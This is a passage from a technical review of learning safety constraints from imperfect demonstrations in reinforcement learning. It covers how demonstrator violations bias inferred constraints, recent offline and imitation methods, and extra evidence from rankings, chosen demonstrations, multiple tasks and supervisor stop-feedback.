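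IRL-Plus's success is also a little surprising. Hugessen and colleagues justify the squared penalty by assuming that demonstrations are safe, so it should weaken the learned constraint wherever a demonstrator broke the rule. In the two-route example with one violation in 20, the penalty would limit the cost of crossing X to about 2.7, so the policy would cross on 32% of trips. One possible reason this did not happen on the half-cheetah is that the violating trajectories spent very little time past the line.

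### What random actions leave out

The benchmark's percentages give the share of trajectories that contain a violation, not the share of steps. A half-cheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps. In the dataset labelled 80%, violations would make up only 0.8% of all demonstrated steps if each violating trajectory broke the constraint for 10 steps, but 40% if each broke it for 500. The same label could therefore describe very different problems for a learner that scores individual steps.

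The location of the violations also matters. Suppose a forbidden wall has 20 cells, a separate shortcut worth −4 runs through each, and the lawful detour is worth −6. Of 100 trips, 80 take the detour and 20 cross the wall. If all 20 cross at the same cell, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm can't forbid that cell but can still forbid the other 19. If each crosses at a different cell, the algorithm can't forbid any part of the wall.

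Clustered violations do more damage to a model with finite penalties than evenly spread ones. When every cell has one crossing, each cell's best-fitting penalty at β = 1 is 6.4. When one cell has all 20 crossings, its penalty falls to 3.4, and a robot would go through it whenever the gain was more than 3.4. At the same violation rate of 20%, a benchmark would therefore favour finite penalties if it spread its violations evenly and the hard likelihood if it clustered them.

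Random actions also make a demonstration worse in ways other than causing violations. A robot that stumbles earns less reward even if it never violates the constraint, so the benchmark's results combine the effects of violations and clumsiness. Liu and colleagues did not include a control experiment to separate the two. Such an experiment could add the same number of random actions, then replace every trajectory that violated the constraint with an equally clumsy one that did not.

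People probably break a rule more often when they gain more by doing so, but the random actions don't become more frequent as that gain rises. A trained agent also doesn't break rules out of habit, through misunderstanding or because of an emergency, as people sometimes do.

A deeper problem with using such a test to choose between methods is that the rule in the benchmark is always real. A learner that never dropped a suspected constraint would look robust, because the experiment never includes a region that looks forbidden but is allowed. To test whether a learner can distinguish violations of a rule from permitted visits, researchers would need pairs of datasets with similar numbers of visits to a region, one recorded with the rule in force and one without it. They could then count how often the learner misses a real constraint and how often it infers one that doesn't exist.

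### Mixed data without a simulator

Many organisations have large logs of past behaviour but no safe way to let a learner experiment. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) develops a version of ICRL for this offline setting. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, it needs a large log of mixed behaviour containing a smaller set of trajectories marked as expert. The method assumes that the expert trajectories are optimal and obey a hard constraint, but it makes no such assumption about the rest of the log.

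The method looks for patterns of behaviour that would earn more reward than the experts did. Like the empty shortcut, each such pattern must break the constraint somewhere, so the learner assigns a cost to at least one of its state-action pairs that the experts never visited. Quan and colleagues report that the method recovers constraints more accurately than the alternatives they tested.

A trajectory that violates the constraints does little harm in the general log, and may even help by showing the learner a higher-reward route. But if the same trajectory is in the expert set, the learner can't mark any state-action pair in it as forbidden, as in Scobee and Sastry's method.

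Lawful but poor trajectories in the expert set can instead cause needless bans. Suppose the experts all take a detour with a reward of −6, and none of them uses another lawful road with a reward of −6.5. The learner has no reason to forbid that road, because its reward is lower than the experts'. Now suppose lawful but clumsy trips with a reward of −8 replace half the expert trips. The experts' average falls to −7, which is below the unused road's reward, so the learner must forbid some part of that road. The overall share of "bad data" is therefore not very informative, because it combines violations with lawful but poor trips.

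The proportion of violations in the data can matter even when the constraint doesn't have to be inferred. *COptiDICE* (2022) trained offline learners that were given the costs, using logs from one policy that kept within the limit and one that exceeded it. The policies' average costs were close, at 0.09 and 0.11. Existing algorithms still violated the limit more when 80% of the log came from the violating policy than when 80% came from the compliant one. Offline learners generally stay close to their data, which can lead them to violate a constraint even when it is specified.

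### Recent scores from clean human demonstrations

Papers published since the 2022 benchmark report results on harder tasks. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) introduced an algorithm called SafeQIL and compared it with ICRL methods on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots that move among hazards. People using a keyboard recorded 40 trajectories for each task. None of these demonstrations had any safety cost, so the comparison doesn't test what happens when demonstrators violate the constraints.

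The table gives the average safety cost per episode. For the single-score ICRL method of Anwar and colleagues, it shows the lower cost of the two configurations tested.

| Task | No constraint | Single-score ICRL | Variational ICRL | SafeQIL | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among obstacles | 49 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 0 |
| Circle inside a boundary | 392 | 34 | 5 | 29 | 0 |
| Press buttons with a car | 299 | 146 | 35 | 70 | 0 |
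| Push an object with a car | 245 | 179 | 56 | 57 | 0 |

SafeQIL reduced costs by 30% to 92% compared with an agent that knew of no constraint. Variational ICRL had lower costs than SafeQIL on three of the tasks, though only narrowly on the last. On the two car tasks, these lower costs came with rewards of −14.1 and −9.1. SafeQIL's rewards there were higher, at −3.8 and −0.6, but still well below the human demonstrators' 14.1 and 7.5. Some results varied a lot between training runs. On the button task, SafeQIL's cost of 70 had a standard deviation of 73 over three runs.

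Even with perfect demonstrations, every method had a cost well above zero on most tasks, while the human's cost was zero. If researchers added violations to these datasets and the costs rose, they would need many more than three training runs to separate the effect of the violations from ordinary variation between runs.

SafeQIL estimates how much reward each action will eventually bring, without trying to recover the constraint. In unfamiliar states, it caps that estimate at the value of a similar demonstrated state. It trains the value of every demonstrated step on the task reward alone, with no safety penalty. This design suggests that SafeQIL would treat a demonstrated violation that increased the task reward as a good step, which would raise the cap for unfamiliar states near it.

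### The closest recent test

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the benchmark's experiment, which varied the share of violations given to a method that infers constraints. The closest is *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026), which is about imitation learning, where the learner copies behaviour without recovering a rule. *DexDICE* uses a safe set of demonstrations that obey the rules but may be slow, and a separate fast set that earn high rewards but may break the rules. The learner also gets a larger unlabelled log. It imitates the fast set as closely as it can while staying among the states and actions that the safe set supports.

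Their main comparison covered 38 simulated tasks, with ten trajectories in each labelled set. Copying the fast set directly kept the average cost within its limit on 5 tasks. DexDICE did so on 31, and on 19 it had the highest reward of any method that stayed within the limit. A policy that stays within the limit counts as safe here but may still commit some violations.

Seo and colleagues then varied the quality of the data on six tasks, with 20 trajectories in each set. In one experiment, they varied the share of fast trajectories that obeyed the rules from 5% to 95%. In another, they varied the share of safe trajectories that were also efficient, while keeping them all compliant. This separated violating demonstrations from merely poor ones, which the 2022 benchmark did not do. The other methods deteriorated sharply as either share fell. DexDICE maintained both safety and reward until 19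 of the 20 fast trajectories broke the rules, which left almost no overlap between the two sets.

This method handles violations in the fast set easily because it never treats that set as evidence of what is allowed. A violation in the safe set is closer to the problem of slips. Seo and colleagues report that DexDICE tolerates moderate corruption there too, perhaps because it has a setting, κ, for the small fraction of safe data it rejects. It compares how common each state-action pair is in the safe set and in the unlabelled log, then rejects the safe data with the lowest ratios.

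Suppose one of 20 safe trips crosses X, while 88% of the trips in the unlabelled log do. The ratio is about 0.06 for X and about 8 for the detour, so X is the first candidate for rejection. With κ at 1%, the value used in the main comparison, the program leaves X open because the crossing makes up 5% of the safe set. With κ just above 5%, the program excludes X. κ works much like a cap on the slip rate, and the engineer again has to choose it without knowing how often the demonstrators slipped.

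The researchers also tested a real wheeled robot that had to reach a goal past two obstacles. One operator recorded 114 runs with a joystick, and the labelled sets were ten fast runs and ten cautious runs from these. The robot trained with DexDICE reached the goal in all ten trials, took 17 seconds on average and never came too close to an obstacle. Ten trials are few, since a robot that came too close in one trial in four would still have about a 6% chance of completing all ten without doing so.

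A robot that copied only the cautious runs took 36 seconds and spent 3.8% of its time too close to the obstacles. Small copying errors can evidently cause violations even when the demonstrations are meant to be safe, so a high violation rate in a trained policy does not prove that its data were bad. The experiment is a limited test of human error because the operator drove fast on purpose and the researchers knew which runs were fast and which were cautious. In an ordinary log, mistakes would be mixed in with careful driving.

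## Further information that tells slips from permission

A log may not show whether X is forbidden, however many trips of the same kind it contains. The learner then needs another kind of information, which can come from someone who judges the recorded trips, makes new trips that the learner has chosen, or watches a robot and stops it. Trips that people made for other purposes can also help.

### Sorting the trips

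Papadimitriou and Brown ask a person to sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The person has to recognise a bad demonstration but not state the rule it broke. For example, a passenger can often tell that a manoeuvre was dangerous without being able to say what distance would have been safe.

The learner converts the groups into pairwise comparisons. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of such choices, which gives the probability that the person prefers trajectory i to trajectory j as

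P(i ≻ j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

where R is the nominal reward minus any penalties. This is the Boltzmann rule for two options, except that the choice is now made by the judge and not by the demonstrator.

In the two-route example, where the trip through X earns 2 more than the detour, the judge should prefer that trip 88% of the time if X is open and β is 1. If the judge calls the trip bad, the learner needs a penalty above 2 for that verdict to be the more likely one. The calculation does not use how often demonstrators crossed X. Even if 15 of 20 trips crossed it, the learner could infer a penalty from a judge who called all 15 bad, so this method can detect a rule that most people break.

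Rankings give little information about the size of a penalty. Once the learned rewards of a good and a bad trip differ by 3, the model already gives the correct order a probability of 95%, so widening the difference to 90 barely improves the fit. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore subtract a margin m from the better trip's score. With a margin of 6, a difference of 3 gives the correct order a probability of only 5%, so the learner has to raise the penalty. To set the margins, the judge estimates the relative sizes of the gaps between groups, for example that the gap between bad and very bad trips is four times the gap between good and bad ones. The program then tries several sets of margins and keeps the one whose learned rewards best match those estimates.

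Like BICRL, the program searches over yes-or-no indicators and penalties, but at each step it only has to add up rewards and penalties along trajectories it already has, rather than solve a planning problem.

### Results with correct rankings

In the first test, a point moved across a plane towards a goal. The penalty was 10 for entering an orange region and 100 for entering a red one. The learner was given the nominal reward and 60 trajectories in each of three groups. Without margins, it identified both regions as constraints, but it needed the margins to capture how much worse the red one was. A comparison method without the yes-or-no indicators also assigned penalties to features that had none. Papadimitriou and Brown repeated the test on a simulated robot arm, with penalties of 20 and 100.

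Two further tests used simulated robots that lost reward whenever they went past a line. The learner had to find the line from 100 good and 100 bad trajectories. The baseline was the soft-constraint method of Gaurav and colleagues, which received 200 demonstrations, some of which violated the constraint.

| | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| True position of the line | 8 | 10 |
| True penalty | 50 | 100 |
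| Mean squared error, rankings | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Mean squared error, soft-constraint method | 69.7 | 103.4 |
| Running time, rankings | 55 minutes | 53 minutes |
| Running time, soft-constraint method | 5.7 hours | 6.3 hours |

The soft-constraint method's errors correspond to distances of about 8 and 10, because it tended to put the line near the robots' starting point. It therefore forbade far too much. Violations usually make a learner allow too much, so they may not explain the method's failure. The comparison was also uneven, since only the ranking method was given information about which trajectories were bad.

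The ranking method's average error on the half-cheetah rose from 0.13 with 50 trajectories in each group to 50.7 with 20. With 20, the standard deviation over five runs was 98.7. One failed run and four good ones would produce roughly that average and standard deviation.

A short slip can be hard to detect even when the ranking is correct. Papadimitriou and Brown compare average reward per step because demonstrations differ in length. If one step in a 500-step trajectory incurs a penalty of 100, the average falls by only 0.2. At β = 1, the modeled probability that a judge prefers an otherwise identical trajectory without the slip is then just 55%.

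Rankings can also make a policy look safer than it is. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) point out that one accident often leads to others, so a few trajectories have very high costs. Suppose nine trajectories cost 0, one costs 100, and the limit on the average cost is 5. The true average is 10, over the limit. A learner that gave the bad trajectory a cost of 10 would rank all the trajectories correctly but estimate the average at 1, under the limit.

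Li and colleagues' remedy also uses labels that mark each trajectory as safe or unsafe. Ordinary training pushes the estimated cost of an unsafe trajectory above zero, the safety limit. They add a "dead zone" and push the cost above a positive number δ instead. They prove that this makes high estimated costs more common, but not that the costs are right, which still depends on δ. The dead zone also strengthens the upward push on the estimated cost of any safe trajectory mislabelled as unsafe.

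### When the judge is wrong

Papadimitriou and Brown did not test incorrect rankings, and their demonstrations came from trained software agents. The two-route example gives some idea of how ranking errors would affect the results.

Suppose a judge regards trips through X as bad but puts each trip in the wrong group 10% of the time, at random. Among pairs that compare the two routes, the detour ranks higher in 81 for every one in which X does. At β = 1 the best-fitting penalty is 2 + ln 81, or about 6.4, so the fit still recovers the constraint. With 20% errors the penalty is 4.8. If the judge only guesses, the penalty falls to 2, not zero, because the model fits inconsistent rankings best by making the two routes equally good. A careless judge could therefore create a penalty for a region that is open.

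A consistent mistake does more damage. Suppose that in the log with 19 detours and one crossing, the judge cares mostly about speed and puts the crossing alone in the good group. That one verdict becomes 19 comparisons, which the likelihood treats as independent. Together they are more than 10²³ times as likely if X is open as if X carries a penalty of 4.94. The trips themselves favour the penalty by a factor of only 8 × 10¹⁵, so the combined evidence favours X being open.

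The same multiplication happened in the point test, where 180 sorted trajectories became 10,800 comparisons. It would be safer to treat a judge's opinion of X as one piece of evidence, however many trips it covers. If such opinions are right 95% of the time, each can change the odds by at most a factor of 19.

Such mistakes seem likely, because people rarely judge safety alone. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) argues that preferences usually mix several aims in unknown proportions, and that most methods need someone to separate the task from safety first. Papadimitriou and Brown separate them by fixing the nominal reward. If the judge dislikes X for a reason that the nominal reward leaves out, such as a bumpy surface, the learner will treat that dislike as a constraint.

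### Choosing the next demonstration

A learner can also request new demonstrations where it is uncertain. Papadimitriou and colleagues suggested using BICRL's posterior for this. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (December 2025) does it for continuous spaces, building on the KKT conditions. It represents the constraint as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty at every point.

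1. Find the points where existing demonstrations pressed against the unknown boundary, and fit the Gaussian process to them.
2. Draw several constraints that are consistent with the fit.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest lawful path between them should touch the boundary near that point.
5. Ask for a demonstration between them, add it to the data and repeat.

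Step 4 depends on the shape of the obstacle. If the boundary bulges outwards, a start and goal on either side of the bulge will make the demonstrator go around it. If the boundary curves inwards, that placement may miss the curve. The shape is unknown in advance, so the learner requests trips suited to each shape.

The tests compared these choices with random starts and goals. For three obstacles and a simulated vehicle that steers like a unicycle, the method classified 99.6% to 100% of sampled points correctly, compared with 94.9% to 99.1% for random choices. For a simulated quadcopter and an hourglass-shaped obstacle, it classified 99.2% correctly, compared with 94.2% for random choices. The remaining errors were mostly near the boundary. With simpler dynamics, the advantage was sometimes less than one percentage point.

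The method assumes compliant demonstrations. In the simulations, an optimiser generated them while enforcing the true constraint, and the paper counts it as an advantage that the learner needs no violating behaviour. If a careless demonstrator drove straight through an obstacle, the program would find no contact with a boundary and add no data from that trip. It would keep the constraint, but it would also learn nothing from a straight trip through a region that was open. A demonstrator who cut a corner might touch no boundary, or appear to touch one that lies too far inside the obstacle.

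A human demonstrator may also be asked to start inside the forbidden region, because the program requires only a 55% probability that a requested start or goal is safe, and for some requests only 30%. If the person refuses, the learner ought to record the refusal because it is informative, but the algorithm has no step for this.

To find out whether a past crossing was a slip, a learner should choose trips mainly by how much the driver would save by crossing the boundary, and less by whether the trip touches it. With β at 1 and a slip rate of 5%, a driver's refusal to take the route through X multiplies the odds of a ban by 8 when the shortcut would save 2, and by 53 when it would save 4. Trips by new drivers are also more useful than trips by the driver who crossed before. But a larger saving also makes a violation more likely, so where the suspected danger is serious, these trips should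 be run in a simulator.

### One region, many tasks

Drivers going to the airport may avoid X for reasons unrelated to any rule. If drivers heading for ten different places all avoid it, a shared rule becomes much more likely.

Suppose that, for each destination, there is a 5% chance that drivers have a hidden reason to avoid X on 95% of trips even without a ban. If all 20 trips in the log go to one destination, 19 detours and one crossing favour a ban by only about 20 to 1, because the hidden reason explains them as well as a ban does. If the trips are instead split evenly among ten destinations, and the shortcut always saves 2, the odds rise to about 2 × 10¹⁰ to 1, even though the crossing lowers them by a factor of about 33. They rise because explaining the detours without a ban would take many separate hidden reasons.

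Kim and colleagues use several tasks mainly to avoid needless prohibitions. Their algorithm trains a separate policy for each task, then chooses the one constraint that best separates all the policies from all the demonstrators. They tested it on a four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty, using ten tasks with different goals in the maze's right-hand column.

On a 10-by-10 map of the maze, the constraint learned from one task included every real wall but also 15 false wall cells, which would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately did not help, since their average had 16 false cells and a combination that kept the strictest value in each cell had 33. Training one constraint on all ten tasks together reproduced the map exactly.

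The maze is an easy case for sharing, because its walls are the same for everyone. Kim and colleagues prove that identifying a constraint completely can take as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, which would be 400 on a 100-cell grid with four actions. They regard this as too demanding, so they give a weaker guarantee. If the learner has trained on enough tasks and new ones resemble them, its policies will on average be nearly as safe and successful as the demonstrators'.

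Their theory requires demonstrators to be safe on average, not on every trip, so safe behaviour elsewhere can outweigh an isolated violation. But the multi-task algorithm can select only a constraint that each task's demonstrators satisfy on average. If drivers to one destination regularly broke the rule, the algorithm could not select the true constraint, even if all other drivers obeyed the rule. The same would happen with a legitimate exception, such as a road that only delivery drivers may use.

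Kim and colleagues tested noisy experts only in single-task problems, one with a speed limit and one with a position limit. They added random noise to every expert action. The learner did not recover the exact constraints, but its policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were as safe. Matching the experts' safety is a modest standard when the experts make mistakes, because the single-task version lets the policy violate the constraint as much as they did.

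### Stopping the robot

A supervisor who stops a robot on its way into X gives more direct evidence of a rule than a driver who avoids X. *Learning Constraints on Autonomous Behavior from Proactive Feedback* (Basich, Mahmud and Zilberstein, 2023) infers constraints from sparse expert interventions alone, according to Papadimitriou and Brown. Basich's doctoral thesis, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, explains that feedback is proactive when the person responds to what they expect the robot to do soon, and not only to what it is doing now.

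The learner has to allow for this anticipation, or it will put the boundary where the supervisor lost patience. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, model the probability of a stop as

P(stop) = 1 − exp(−α × expected future cost),

where costs further ahead count for less, by a factor γ per step. Suppose a robot will incur a cost of 1 in five steps. With α = 1 and γ = 0.8, the supervisor stops it now with a probability of 28%. A more far-sighted supervisor with γ = 0.98 does so with a probability of 60%.

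Poletti and colleagues also asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a simulated robot among hazards and say when they would stop it. In three of the four videos with plotted results, the typical human stopping time was close to the model's for at least one value of γ, though no single value was meant to fit everyone. The model did not match the human stopping time in the fourth.

A supervisor's silence is also evidence of permission. Korkmaz and Bıyık, in *MILE*, learn a policy partly from the moments when a person chose not to intervene. In the model of Poletti and colleagues with α = 1, a supervisor overlooks an immediate cost of 1 with a probability of 37%. One crossing of X without a stop therefore lowers the odds of such a cost by a factor of only 2.7. Five crossings lower them by a factor of about 150, but only if the supervisor was paying attention each time, because a supervisor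 who was looking away would not have intervened either.

### What each source costs

The sources differ in how much work they need and in which explanations they can rule out.

| Source | Human effort | Main assumption | Ambiguity it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Sorting recorded trips | The judge can recognise a bad trip, and the nominal reward is right | Whether a crossing was a mistake | How severe it was, unless the judge also compares the gaps |
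| Chosen demonstrations | A few new trips | Demonstrators comply and are locally optimal | Where the boundary lies | Whether an earlier crossing was a slip |
| Several tasks | Little, if the logs exist, but each task needs a known reward | All tasks share the rule | Whether people avoid a region because of a rule or because of their task | Exceptions that apply to one task |
| Interventions | Continuous attention | The supervisor predicts the robot's behaviour correctly | Whether someone objects to a crossing | Exactly where the forbidden region begins |

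Rankings are probably the best place to start for an existing log, because they need no new driving and address the crossing directly. In the log with nine crossings in 20 trips, the odds were about 20 to 1 against a ban. If a judge who is right about such rules 95% of the time calls the crossings mistakes, the odds return to about even. Two new drivers could then make the trip with a shortcut that saves 4. If both refuse it, the odds are about 2,800 to 1 in favour of a ban, and if both take it, about 390 to 1 against.
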